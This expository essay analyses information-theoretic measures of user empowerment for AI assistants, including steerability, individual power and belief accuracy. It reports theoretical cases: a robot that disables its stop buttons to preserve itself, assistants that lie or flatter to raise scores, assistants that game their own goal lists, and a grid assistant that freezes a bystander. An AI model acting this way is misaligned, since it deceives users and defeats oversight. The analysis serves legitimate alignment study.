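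The raters found 60% of the reproductions unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. Practice helped little. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Much of the improvement between a person's first attempt and their best one may also have been luck. A language model that was given only the first prompt, without the goal or any of the images, and rewrote it at random achieved 52% of the improvement that people did with the same number of attempts.

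People's descriptions were only part of the problem. Raters judged the prompt to be a better description of the goal image than of the image the model produced in 54% of first attempts and 62% of last attempts.

A smaller study with text had similar results. Sixty-two people tried to get five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rewrite a news headline so that it matched a given version. Raters were very satisfied about 17% of the time, and the last attempt beat the first in 47% of cases, which is no better than chance. Participants were not allowed to use words that appeared only in the target headline, so that they couldn't just tell the model to repeat it. That rule makes the task harder than most real ones. Someone who wants a livelier headline would also accept many versions, so the study probably understates how often users get something that serves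 their purpose.

### Better steering with fewer bits

The team then tried to improve steering for an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. After the first prompt, users chose between two variations of the current image, or kept the one they had, instead of rewriting the prompt. In another version, the program learned how large the variations should be at each stage through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It trained with a simulated user, and 500 people took part in the final test.

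| How users steered after the first prompt | Everyday images: last attempt better than first | Tile patterns: last attempt better than first |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Picking from random variations | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Picking from trained variations | 74.2% | 70.7% |

The average improvement in similarity was more than twice as large with trained variations as with rewritten prompts.

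People got closer to what they wanted by choosing among suggested images than by rewriting the prompt, which is a problem for a measure based on bits. A choice among three images carries at most 1.58 bits, so four rounds carry at most 6.3, while a rewritten prompt can carry hundreds. A developer guided by channel capacity would therefore keep the text box and discard the images. The images helped more because people could recognise and use the few options they offered, but could not predict the effects of the vast number of prompts they could write.

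Steerability also has a weakness. A model that can produce only one output is perfectly steerable, because no one can fail to obtain it. Vafa and his co-authors showed a milder form of this by restricting an image model to a few random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. People could then steer the model more accurately, but it could produce only a narrower range of images. Rewarding steerability alone would encourage such restrictions, so both gaps have to count.

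### Influence over the assistant as its plasticity

In robotics, a person's influence usually means influence over their own future. *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, a 2017 paper by Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, is an early attempt to base a robot's conduct on empowerment. According to *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Salge and Polani distinguish human empowerment from the robot's own. The 2020 paper trains a robot to prefer situations in which the people near it are most empowered, so it learns not to obstruct them. A robot in a corridor can leave people empowered by keeping out of their way, but a chat assistant can't, because the user has influence only through the assistant's own behaviour.

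*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as the extent to which its observations affect its actions. In a conversation, the assistant observes the user's messages and acts by replying. The user's empowerment over the replies is therefore the same quantity as the assistant's plasticity, and the assistant's empowerment over the user's messages is the user's plasticity.

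Their measure, directed information, suits conversations better than the 2005 definition of empowerment because users can read each reply before they write again. For messages M and replies R it is

I(M→R) = Σ I(M₁, …, Mᵢ; Rᵢ | R₁, …, Rᵢ₋₁),

summed over all turns i. It counts how much the messages so far reveal about the next reply beyond what the earlier replies already revealed. Ordinary mutual information splits exactly into the influence in each direction:

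I(M;R) = I(M→R) + I(R→M).

Suppose a tenant asks for help with a letter, and the assistant randomly suggests either a firm letter or a polite one. She asks for whichever it suggested, and it writes that letter. The mutual information between her messages and its replies is 1 bit, but all of it is the assistant's influence over her. If she ignores the suggestion and picks one of the two at random, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but now all of it is her influence over the assistant. A developer who used ordinary mutual information couldn't distinguish these two cases.

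Abel and colleagues also prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and its empowerment over the same stretch of interaction can't exceed a limit set by the number of possible signals. An assistant therefore can't be as responsive as possible and as influential as possible at once. The limit is far too high to prevent manipulation. With messages of a hundred tokens it is about 1,561 bits per turn, so an assistant can stay well below it while both responding to its user and manipulating her.

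Plasticity is also different from obedience. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob play poker. With more chips, Alice can make more bets, which makes her more empowered and Bob potentially more plastic. But Bob responds to her bets in order to beat her.

### Responsiveness and compliance

An invented example shows what an assistant would gain from each of these measures. A tenant is equally likely to want any of four kinds of letter to her landlord, and her request makes clear which one she wants.

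| What the assistant does | Her influence over the reply in bits | How often she gets the kind of letter she asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Writes that letter with correct facts | 2 | Always |
| Writes that letter with the wrong deadline | 2 | Always |
| Swaps the four letters in pairs, so she gets the other one | 2 | Never |
| Repeats her request | 2 | Never |
| Writes the same letter whatever she asks for | 0 | One time in four |

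Mutual information rewards responsiveness, meaning that different requests lead to different replies, and it is the same for the first four assistants. A measure of steerability also rewards compliance, so it separates the first two from the others. Neither measure rewards a correct deadline or a letter that gets the deposit back.

A developer can still defend steerability as the part of empowerment that developers can measure and control. The logs contain both messages and replies, so measuring steerability doesn't require finding out whether the landlord paid. Developers can control it because training changes how a model replies.

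There is also a mathematical argument for caring about the reply. If the user's message M affects some later event Y only through the reply R, then

I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;R).

Users of an unresponsive assistant therefore can't influence the world through it. But the inequality gives only an upper bound, usually a very loose one. Whether the tenant gets her deposit back is at most 1 bit, while a responsive assistant can easily give her hundreds of bits of influence over the wording of her letter. Once she can get the letter she needs, more influence over the wording doesn't help her get the deposit back.

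### Refusals and requests for flattery

The defence assumes that greater control over the reply is good for the user and acceptable to everyone else. Refusals complicate this assumption. Suppose a tenant can choose among sixteen kinds of letter, one of which impersonates a lawyer, and the assistant refuses to write that one. The channel capacity is still 4 bits, because the refusal is itself a distinct reply. If the assistant refuses two kinds with the same sentence, the capacity falls only to 3.91 bits. Maximising channel capacity therefore gives an assistant little incentive to comply with harmful requests, but it also barely penalises a needless refusal, even of the only letter the user wanted.

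If a tenant asks for a letter that impersonates a lawyer and the assistant refuses, the refusal counts fully against steerability, provided the model is capable of writing the letter. A developer could then raise the score by training the assistant to impersonate lawyers on request. If the model had never learned to write such a letter, the failure would count as a producibility gap instead, although the tenant would notice no difference. The sensible remedy is to exclude harmful goals from the measurement. Steerability would then be useful for detecting needless refusals, but someone would first have to decide which requests are harmful, and no measure of influence over text can settle that.

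Requests for flattery are a harder test because they need not harm anyone else. Suppose a novelist sends an assistant her first chapter and asks it to call the chapter brilliant. She has 1 bit of influence over the verdict if the assistant would write praise or criticism as requested, and none if it would give the same honest assessment either way. A reward for influence over the reply would therefore train it to write whichever verdict she asks for. That may be harmless if she wants a cheerful blurb for a friend's party, but it is worse if she is deciding whether to leave her job. The outcome this reward measures doesn't include what she comes to believe about her chances as a novelist.

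The measure does penalize flattery that ignores the work. An assistant that calls every chapter brilliant gives the same verdict whatever the novelist submits. If her action is choosing which draft to send, and she is equally likely to send a good one or a bad one, an honest reviewer who can tell them apart gives her 1 bit of influence and the flatterer gives her none. But people often express their hopes in the same message as their work, and the formula doesn't specify which of the two the verdict should depend on. When a tenant asks whether a deadline has passed, her hopes should not affect the answer, yet an assistant that let them do so could score higher.

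## What the user can bring about in the world

A tenant who asks an assistant for a firm letter to her landlord usually wants it so that she can get her deposit back. Most people consult an assistant for similar reasons, such as finding a job, a cheaper mortgage or a treatment that works. If the reply matters only as a means to these outcomes, a measure of the user's influence should be based on the outcomes.

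Supporters of empowerment also argue more generally that, although people's aims differ and change, money, health, knowledge and free time help with nearly all of them. An assistant that gave its user more of these would help her even if it didn't know her aims or she later changed them. Influence over the wording of a reply doesn't help with such a wide range of aims.

Critics answer that the result depends almost entirely on how one specifies influence. Changing the time horizon alone can reverse it. Suppose someone asks what to do with her savings. An assistant that looks a month ahead advises her to spend the money, because that opens up more possibilities than leaving it in the bank. One that looks thirty years ahead advises her never to spend anything, because nearly every purchase closes off some possibilities. Both give bad advice, even though each could be described as maximising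 her influence over her life.

### Goals and the chance of reaching them

The most detailed proposal for measuring influence over the world counts the goals a person could reach. Heitzig and Potham set out a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derive a revised one from axioms in their 2026 paper. A goal is a set of states of the world. For example, "the deposit is back" is the set of all states in which the money is in the tenant's account. The assistant needs a list of possible goals and a model of how she would pursue each one, but it makes no assumption about which goal she actually has.

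The calculation begins with goal-attainment capability, the discounted probability that a person who pursued a given goal would reach it. For a goal g and a state s,

C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s, and otherwise C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g),

where s′ is the next state. If everything ends without the goal, C is zero. For example, if an application succeeds 80% of the time, the decision takes two steps and γ is 0.95, the tenant's capability for getting her deposit back is 0.72. The person's individual power combines these values over all the goals on the list:

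individual power = log2 Σ C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from requirements they consider reasonable. Renaming the goals, or adding one that nobody can reach, must not change the score. The scores of unrelated situations must add up. Being sure of one goal must also count for more than having an even chance of two, and this preference for reliability forces ζ above 1. They suggest ζ = 2, which the calculations below use.

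The discount factor γ sets the horizon. If a step is one month, a course certain to end in a qualification after a year adds 0.79 to the sum at γ = 0.99 but 0.08 at γ = 0.9. Something she could buy today adds 1 in both cases. The objection about savings therefore applies to this measure too, although the designer has to state the horizon.

### A comparison with channel capacity

If a person can reach any of k goals with certainty, each goal contributes 1 to the sum and individual power is log2 k bits. Channel capacity is also log2 k bits when the person can choose among k distinct outcomes. The two measures differ when outcomes depend partly on chance, as in this invented example of a traveller whose possible goals are to visit Rome, Oslo, Lisbon or Prague. The calculation ignores delay.

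| What the traveller can choose | Channel capacity in bits | Individual power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or Oslo, for certain | 1 | 1 |
| A mystery trip to Rome or Oslo, or one to Lisbon or Prague | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing; the trip always goes to Rome | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing; the trip goes to one of the four at random | 0 | −2 |

The destination always reveals which mystery trip the traveller picked, so the choice between them has a capacity of 1 bit. But someone who wants to see Prague gets there only half the time. Heitzig and Potham prove a relationship between the measures for a single decision by a perfectly rational person whose possible goals are the individual outcomes. Individual power is then at least

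max [I(A;Y) − (ζ − 1) × H(Y|A)],

where H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the action is known. For the mystery trips this is 1 − 1, or zero.

Unlike mutual information, individual power also depends on whether people get what they were trying to get. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, one interface delivers whichever of two goals a person pursues 90% of the time. A second interface also delivers a goal 90% of the time, but always the one the person isn't pursuing. The mutual information between the person's goal and the outcome is 0.9 bits in both cases. Individual power is 0.70 bits with the first interface but falls to negative infinity with the second, because every capability is zero.

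The measures were also compared in 1,000 simulated environments, each with 50 situations in which a person makes one choice with uncertain results. Every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was swapped. Even so, ranking the situations by capacity and by a quantity that rises with individual power gave only moderately similar orders, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.58, where 1 means the same order.

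A less attractive property is that individual power can rise without the user gaining any choice. The traveller has no choice in either of the last two rows of the table, but a fixed destination scores 2 bits more than a random one. Suppose a landlord will toss a coin to decide whether to return a deposit, and the possible goals are that he returns it and that he keeps it. The tenant's individual power is −1 bit. An assistant could raise it to zero by ensuring that he returns the money or by ensuring that he keeps it, because the score doesn't depend on which goal is reached.

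The full objective can still favor the right outcome, because it also counts the person's power at later times, and a tenant with money can do more next month than one without it. But the assistant will prefer that outcome only if it correctly predicts what the tenant could do with the money.

### How many options to offer

In Heitzig and Potham's work, an assistant that maximises channel capacity offers as many options as it can. Theirs stops earlier, because people make more mistakes with longer lists. They assume that a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the option the person wants is worth 1 and all others are worth 0. Individual power is then highest when the number of options is about

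k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is 6.4, so an assistant asked to suggest a restaurant would list six. The table applies the formula to lists of different lengths.

| Options offered | Chance of picking the wanted one | Individual power in bits | Channel capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 40 | 16% | 0.02 | 5.32 |

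The recommendation of six restaurants assumes that the user chooses very poorly. Few people who want the Thai restaurant would pick a different one from a list of six 40% of the time. With β = 5, meaning that a person picks the better of two options 99% of the time, the formula recommends 147 restaurants. Lowering ζ to 1.5 with the original β doubles the recommendation to about 13. The result supports the idea that a list can be too long, but a developer can't use it to decide how long a list should be without measurements of how often real users choose badly.

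The model also leaves out most of what an assistant can do to make a long list easier to choose from. It treats every unwanted option as equally easy to pick by mistake, but an assistant could sort the restaurants, describe their differences or first ask what kind of food the person likes.

### Confirmations, commitments and the stop button

Under Heitzig and Potham's confirmation formula, the recommended number of checks rises and then falls as a person's error rate increases. With the same penalty for delay, the assistant asks for no confirmations at an error rate of 1%, one at 10%, two at 30% and one again at 48%. Someone who errs 48% of the time also often fails to confirm correct orders, so more checks mostly mean starting over.

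The formula includes the error rate and the loss from delay but not the stakes, so it gives the same number of checks for renaming a file as for wiping a disk. Heitzig and Potham separately argue for caution about irreversible acts because obeying removes the person's ability to reverse the choice later. Their proof leaves this out by assuming an assistant whose objective counts only the person's current power.

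The value of a commitment can be measured in bits. Suppose a user wants either to archive or to delete her old emails. She knows that the assistant will archive them if she says one of "clean up" and "clear out" and delete them if she says the other, but she doesn't know which phrase does which. She has an even chance of getting the result she wants, whichever it is, and her individual power is −1 bit. If the assistant tells her what each phrase does and commits to following that, she can get either result for certain and her power is 1 bit. Channel capacity is 1 bit before and after the commitment, because the phrases always had different effects.

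In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham produced this incentive by having the robot assume that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They say they chose this assumption for the behaviour it encourages, not for its realism. The 2026 proof uses a weaker assumption, that the person considers possible anything the robot hasn't ruled out, but it also requires the person to be perfectly rational and the commitment to be binding. For an assistant, a permission setting that blocks deletion is binding, but a sentence in a chat is not.

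They extend the idea to a robot with a few buttons, which it labels with different ways of behaving. The robot should choose the behaviours that together serve as many of the person's possible goals as it can. They suggest finding these behaviours by repeatedly grouping goals that the same behaviour serves well. The equivalent in a chat would be a few commands or modes with clear descriptions, such as "edit lightly" and "rewrite freely", offered before the assistant knows which one the user needs.

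Less reassuringly, the robot in this model sometimes disables the buttons that stop it. A person has more power while the robot is active, and the robot decides whether the person has a pause button and a button that destroys it. It usually disables the second, because destroying the robot would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to press it too often or its help adds too much to the person's power. In one calculation, the robot's help raises the person's power from 90 bits to 100, and the robot leaves the pause button enabled only if the chance of the person pressing it at any given moment is below about one in eleven. An assistant with this objective could therefore have a reason to remove the stop button from users who interrupt it often. Developers can avoid this by not giving the assistant control over the button.

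All these results are proofs and calculations about small invented games. Heitzig and Potham have not tested them with language models or real users, and leave methods for large, realistic settings to later work. The results show what the objective would favour if the assistant's model of the world and of its user were correct.

### One holiday or forty hotels

Any measure that counts goals depends on how finely someone divides them. Suppose a user has some money and two free weeks, and the assistant can arrange either a holiday or a choice of four training courses for her. If "a holiday" is one goal, the holiday gives her zero bits and the courses give her 2. If she can choose among forty hotels and a stay at each counts as a separate goal, the holiday gives her 5.32 bits and the assistant should arrange that instead, even though her situation is the same.

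Splitting a goal can also lower the score. If a travel agent assigns one of the forty hotels at random, each hotel has a capability of 1/40, and the same holiday scores −5.32 bits. So splitting a goal raises individual power when the user controls the detail and lowers it when she doesn't, whether or not she cares about the detail.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues criticise channel capacity for counting details that nobody cares about. They point out that people want a clean room but don't mind where each particle of dust lies. Individual power avoids this problem only if the list of goals leaves such details out. In their example, a robot offers a person a board of useless switches. If the list included every setting of the switches, the board would count as valuable again.

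Heitzig and Potham warned in 2025 that treating every state as a goal would behave badly when someone refines the model of the world. The appendix to the 2026 paper acknowledges that some goals have many more variations than others and that a list of goals can be manipulated. It then considers treating every state as a goal so that nobody has to write a list. This removes the arbitrary choice of what to list, but the result then depends more on another arbitrary choice, how finely the model divides the world into states. The holiday would count forty times if the model distinguishes the hotels.

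A language model could supply the list of possible goals, and Heitzig and Potham hope to derive them from what such models have learned about people in general. A list made this way would probably include "go on holiday" before it included forty separate hotels. But the assistant must not be able to influence the list, because it could raise its score by splitting each goal it already serves into several. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also say that a robot could manipulate the choice of goals, and they leave the details and a remedy to a companion paper.

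Another possibility, mentioned in the 2026 paper, is to weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it. Forty choices of hotel could then together get the same weight as one holiday. This seems the most promising repair, but it brings back the need to find out what people want, as did the correction that effective empowerment needs when its outcomes are texts.

### Events after the chat

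A user who sends a letter demanding money she is owed may get it a month after her conversation with the assistant, which usually never finds out. Training can therefore reward the assistant only for the outcome a model predicts, and that model has to predict the behaviour of landlords, courts and employers as well as the user's. If it overestimates how well firm letters work, training will favour them over a dispute service, however often they fail.

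Heitzig and Potham call this danger "wishful thinking". An assistant that helps to shape its own model of the world, or its own list of goals, may drift towards versions that make its work look successful. They recommend independent attempts to break the whole system. Because some actions only appear to empower people, they also recommend that the assistant favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. This limits the damage from errors in the model but doesn't correct them.

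A developer could check the predictions by asking users some weeks later what they had wanted and whether it happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show what such records can establish. Let p be the share of cases in which the user's goal came about, and q the share one would expect if outcomes had nothing to do with goals. Then the outcomes reveal at least

p log2(p/q) + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(1 − q))

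bits about what users were trying to do. With sixteen equally likely goals, a success rate of 70% and a chance rate of 10%, this is 1.49 bits out of a possible 4.

The formula doesn't require a model of how users would have pursued goals they never had, but someone does have to find out which goal each user had. The result can also mislead when read alone. If no user ever got what they wanted and the chance rate was 10%, it would still be 0.15 bits, because consistent failure is informative too. A developer who has collected p would probably learn more from p itself. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound to monitor a system and not to train it, since rewarding the system for a higher score would corrupt the measurement.

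### Options that people want to give up

Rewarding an assistant for keeping possibilities open can work against the user's goal. Du and colleagues' copilot for Lunar Lander hovered when empowerment had too much weight. The goal of the game was to land, but a landed craft can't go anywhere else. They also acknowledge that an assistant may fail when the user can reach a goal only by losing empowerment, such as a goal at the end of a tunnel.

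Many ordinary requests are for help with things that limit the user's options, such as signing a lease, accepting a job, having a child or blocking gambling sites on a phone. A person who wants to stop gambling asks for the block because having the option to gamble harms them. An assistant that maximised the number of reachable outcomes would have a reason to advise against the block.

Individual power is better suited to such requests because "has stopped gambling" can be one of the goals. If the user would relapse without the block, her capability for that goal is low, and the block raises it. Whether the assistant installs one then depends on how many goals the block takes away and on whether the model of her behaviour includes the relapse.

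But the assistant still has a reason to delay. In the confirmation example, the person has 0.89 bits of power while the assistant is waiting for one confirmation and zero once it has carried out the order, because one goal has been achieved and the other no longer can be. The assistant obeys because it has bound itself to do so. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually in other cases too, since people whose orders never take effect can't achieve anything. A developer would still be wise to check how long the assistant delays before obeying.

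Du and colleagues acknowledge that their variance estimate assumes equal noise, an assumption that would matter more outside a simulation. Applied to savings, the estimate would favour a volatile investment over a steady one, even though the saver controls neither result, whereas individual power would penalise the volatility.

### Harm to the user and to other people

An option can also be dangerous. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to weigh the power a person gains from having a dangerous means against the power they would lose by using it. The assistant would provide the means only if it thought self-harm very unlikely, and would be even more reluctant if the means could harm others. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a hypothesis and don't prove it. This reasoning also covers only harm that leaves someone less able to reach their goals, so the objective would not penalize the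 assistant for a letter that humiliates the landlord but leaves him as capable as before.

People who never speak to the assistant can lose options too. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for one manager, making it harder for everyone else to meet. They studied this kind of loss in simulated five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant working only for the user. The user and the bystander each walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere when reached. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of assistant abilities and trained assistants either to raise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant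 that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses, empowerment assistant | Bystander loses, goal-inference assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are clear. Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner by a box because moving it did not benefit the user. The goal-inference assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the two people were close together. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistant had less to gain from freezing the bystander because its estimates already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

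The 27% may look better than it should, because the random assistant used for comparison presumably also froze the bystander sometimes, which would make it easier for a trained assistant to do no worse. The experiment is also very different from a conversation, but it does show that an assistant can harm bystanders without any instruction to do so, and that an empowerment objective is not the worst choice in this respect.

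One remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, which the researchers tested in a further 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user collected significantly less reward. The researchers also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them could do.

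Heitzig and Potham build this concern into their objective from the start. They combine the individual power I of everyone affected into

total power = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI),

where a higher ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1 and a user and a bystander have 1 bit each, which makes the total zero. If the assistant raises the user to 10 bits and reduces the bystander to zero, the total falls slightly below zero. No gain for the user, however large, would make up for the bystander's last bit. With ξ = 2, unlimited gains for three people wouldn't make up for it either.

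A scheduling assistant with this objective would leave the other teams some rooms. But Heitzig and Potham describe the objective's inequality aversion as possibly extreme, and it could make an assistant hesitant to help with ordinary competition. Someone who applies for a job takes an option away from another applicant. The assistant would have to estimate what else each applicant could do, without ever having spoken to the other one.

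### Useful falsehoods

If an objective rewards only what people can bring about, their beliefs matter only as a means to that. True information usually helps, so an assistant with this objective would tell the tenant about the dispute service. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge an exception, in which their assistant misleads people about one another. This could happen where people would do better by cooperating but don't trust each other enough to try.

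Suppose two neighbours share a leaking roof. Each would pay half the cost of a repair if she were sure that the other would pay too, but neither is sure. An assistant that advises both could falsely tell each that the other has already agreed. Both would then pay, and both could use rooms that they couldn't use before. The assistant could also achieve this honestly by passing on each neighbour's offer to pay if the other does. The objective doesn't reward honesty in itself, and because it discounts delayed outcomes, the lie scores higher if it works faster.

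They suggest adding a penalty that grows with the divergence between what people believe others will do and what the assistant's model predicts. This would discourage the assistant from lying about other people's likely behaviour and encourage it to share what it knows. The penalty would work well against a lie that stays false, for instance if one neighbour pays and the other never intended to. It might not catch the lie about the roof, because each neighbour correctly comes to believe that the other will pay, and is wrong only about an agreement that never took place.

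The penalty also covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour. Suppose the tenant tends to put things off and would recover her deposit only half the time, even if she wanted it. The assistant tells her that the application deadline is tomorrow, although it is two months away, and her chance rises to 90%. If she can always choose not to recover the money, her individual power rises from 0.32 bits to 0.86. The penalty doesn't apply, because she was deceived about a date. A designer would have to reward accurate beliefs for their own sake to give the assistant a reason to tell her the real deadline.

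## What the user comes to believe and decide

An assistant rewarded only for results in the world has an incentive to deceive its user whenever a falsehood would achieve them faster. A designer can respond by also rewarding effects on the user's beliefs and decisions. In many conversations, these are the results the user wants anyway. For example, she may want to know whether her lease lets her leave early, or to decide whether to change careers.

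"Empowerment over beliefs" can mean three different things, each with its own formula.

| Name | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over belief | How much the user's messages determine what she later believes | I(messages; later beliefs) |
| Accuracy | How well her later beliefs track the facts | I(facts; later beliefs) |
| Ownership | How far her judgment depends on her own reasons and values | I(values; judgment) |

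Only influence over belief is empowerment in the original sense, because a user chooses her messages but not the facts, and she can't simply choose her values.

### Why a flatterer gets the highest score

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her lease allows her to leave early, as half of such leases do. In her message she mentions her hunch, which is right 70% of the time. She then believes whatever the assistant tells her. The table compares five invented assistants. Influence is the channel capacity from her message to her belief for a given lease.

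| What the assistant tells her | Influence over belief in bits | Information about the lease in her belief, in bits | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever she already suspected | 1 | 0.12 | 70% |
| The opposite of what she suspected | 1 | 0.12 | 30% |
| The correct reading of the lease | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| The reverse of the correct reading | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| That she can leave, whatever the lease | 0 | 0 | 50% |

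If an assistant always confirms a user's hunch about her lease, she has the most influence possible over what she comes to believe, since she could have reached either answer by suggesting it. She has no such influence when the assistant reads the lease correctly, because its answer doesn't depend on what she suspects. A designer who maximised this influence would therefore train an assistant that always agrees with users, or one that always contradicts them, which scores the same.

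A user's messages should affect what she comes to believe when they contain evidence. If she pastes in a lease clause that the assistant hasn't seen, its answer should change. A measure of accuracy already rewards the assistant for using the clause, but measuring the user's influence over her beliefs also counts the effect of messages that contain no evidence, such as those that only express her hopes.

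Accuracy is a better target, but mutual information measures it badly. As with the swapped letters, an assistant that always gives the reverse of the correct reading gets the highest score, even though the tenant is always wrong.

Counting right answers would fix this, but it leaves out confidence. Suppose she is 70% sure of her hunch, and such hunches are right 70% of the time. Her average surprise on learning the truth, measured by −log2 q as for predicted text, is 0.88 bits. If a flatterer makes her 99% sure without giving her any evidence, she is still right 70% of the time, but her average surprise rises to 2.00 bits. By this measure, she is worse off than someone who knows nothing about the lease, who would give each answer a probability of one half and average 1 bit.

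### How true examples can mislead

An assistant can cause this kind of overconfidence without saying anything false, even in a rational user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who has a hypothesis and receives examples that the assistant draws from that hypothesis instead of from the world.

Suppose a user is trying to work out which numbers a machine accepts. She thinks it equally likely that the machine accepts only the ten multiples of ten up to 100, or every whole number from 1 to 100. She mentions multiples of ten, so the assistant gives her 20, 70 and 40 as examples. If she assumes that it picked them at random from all the numbers the machine accepts, each example is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, and after three she is 99.9% sure of that rule. In fact the machine accepts every whole number from 1 to 100, so three true examples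 have convinced her of something false. Three examples picked at random would have had a 99.9% chance of including a number that refuted the narrow rule.

The user's reasoning was correct except for her assumption that the assistant had picked its examples at random. Checking an assistant's statements one by one would therefore miss this kind of distortion.

The paper also reports an experiment with a similar number puzzle. Among the 105 people who worked with GPT in its default form, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. The effect was small, at 0.24 standard deviations, and people varied widely. Rising confidence isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The researchers put more weight on a comparison with participants who received random sequences. Those participants saw numbers that fitted the true rule but not their own guess, which people with a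 flattering assistant did not.

Flattery can also affect decisions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied real conflicts between people. According to the summary in *Who's in Charge?*, talking to a flattering model made people less willing to repair the relationship.

### Judgments that follow the user's own values

Accurate beliefs don't guarantee that a decision is the user's own. Suppose people ask whether to take a steady job or go freelance, and half care most about security and half about independence. If each person follows their priority 90% of the time, ownership is 0.53 bits. If the assistant talks everyone into the steady job, ownership is zero, even if everything it told them was true.

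As with effective empowerment, the score falls to zero if the state already includes the person's values, however freely she decides. For an individual, the question is whether she would have decided differently if she had different values. A developer could approximate the answer by simulating users who differ only in their values, but can't get it from real logs.

A score of zero can also be acceptable. If everyone who asks about driving home drunk decides to take a taxi, their judgment doesn't vary with their values, and nobody should want it to. A good argument that convinces everyone has the same effect on the score as pressure that nobody can resist.

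### Values that form during the conversation

Ownership is harder to define when users don't yet know what they care about. A student who asks what to study may work this out during the conversation. The designer then has to choose whether to define ownership by the values the student starts with or the ones she ends with. In the next table, users end up caring most about either security or independence, and they always decide according to that priority. The two priorities are equally common unless the assistant pushes everyone the same way.

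| Users on arrival | What the assistant does | Ownership by earlier values, in bits | Ownership by later values, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a priority | Helps each user apply it | 1 | 1 |
| Have a priority | Talks everyone into security | 0 | 0 |
| Have a priority | Talks each user into one or the other at random | 0 | 1 |
| Undecided | Asks questions that help each user find what suits them | 0 | 1 |
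| Undecided | Talks each user into one or the other at random | 0 | 1 |

If the designer uses earlier values, an assistant scores zero for helping an undecided student, because she had no priority for her judgment to depend on. An assistant that gives students priorities at random gets the maximum score if the designer uses later values. It scores higher than one that persuades every student to adopt the same priority, because the score increases with the variety of priorities, whatever its source.

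The designer could instead compare the student's later values with facts about her that the conversation can't change, such as which subjects she has enjoyed. Those facts would predict her choice if the assistant's questions had helped her understand herself, but not if the assistant had picked a priority for her at random. But people also change their values for reasons that have little to do with their past. Someone may stop eating meat after learning how farms treat animals, and that change would count as interference under this test.

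Comparing a person's values before and after a conversation probably cannot distinguish growth from manipulation. The difference seems to depend on how the change came about, particularly whether the person had a fair chance to examine the reasons for it.

### Situational disempowerment as a rival idea

In *Who's in Charge?*, a large study of how an assistant affects its users' minds, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and two colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions don't align with their values. The study doesn't use mutual information.

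They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe, wrongly, that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic needs first when that isn't what they really value. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they submit because they are short of time. In that last case their beliefs and values are intact, but the action doesn't express them.

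The first axis corresponds to accuracy and the second to ownership, while the third adds what the person does. None of the axes corresponds to influence over belief, so an assistant earns no credit under the framework for flattering the user. The researchers define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, and they think each person has to discover these for themselves. This view allows for values that take shape in conversation, but it doesn't include a test for whether a person discovered a value or was persuaded of it.

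Sharma's definition of disempowerment is based on outcomes, whereas empowerment in the information sense measures what a person could bring about. The person who submits the misleading comment could still have written their own, so their channel capacity is unchanged, but they have been disempowered under Sharma's definition. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values isn't situationally disempowered, although he can influence very little. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars isn't either. In one place, however, the researchers write that what matters is "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond", which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on outcomes.

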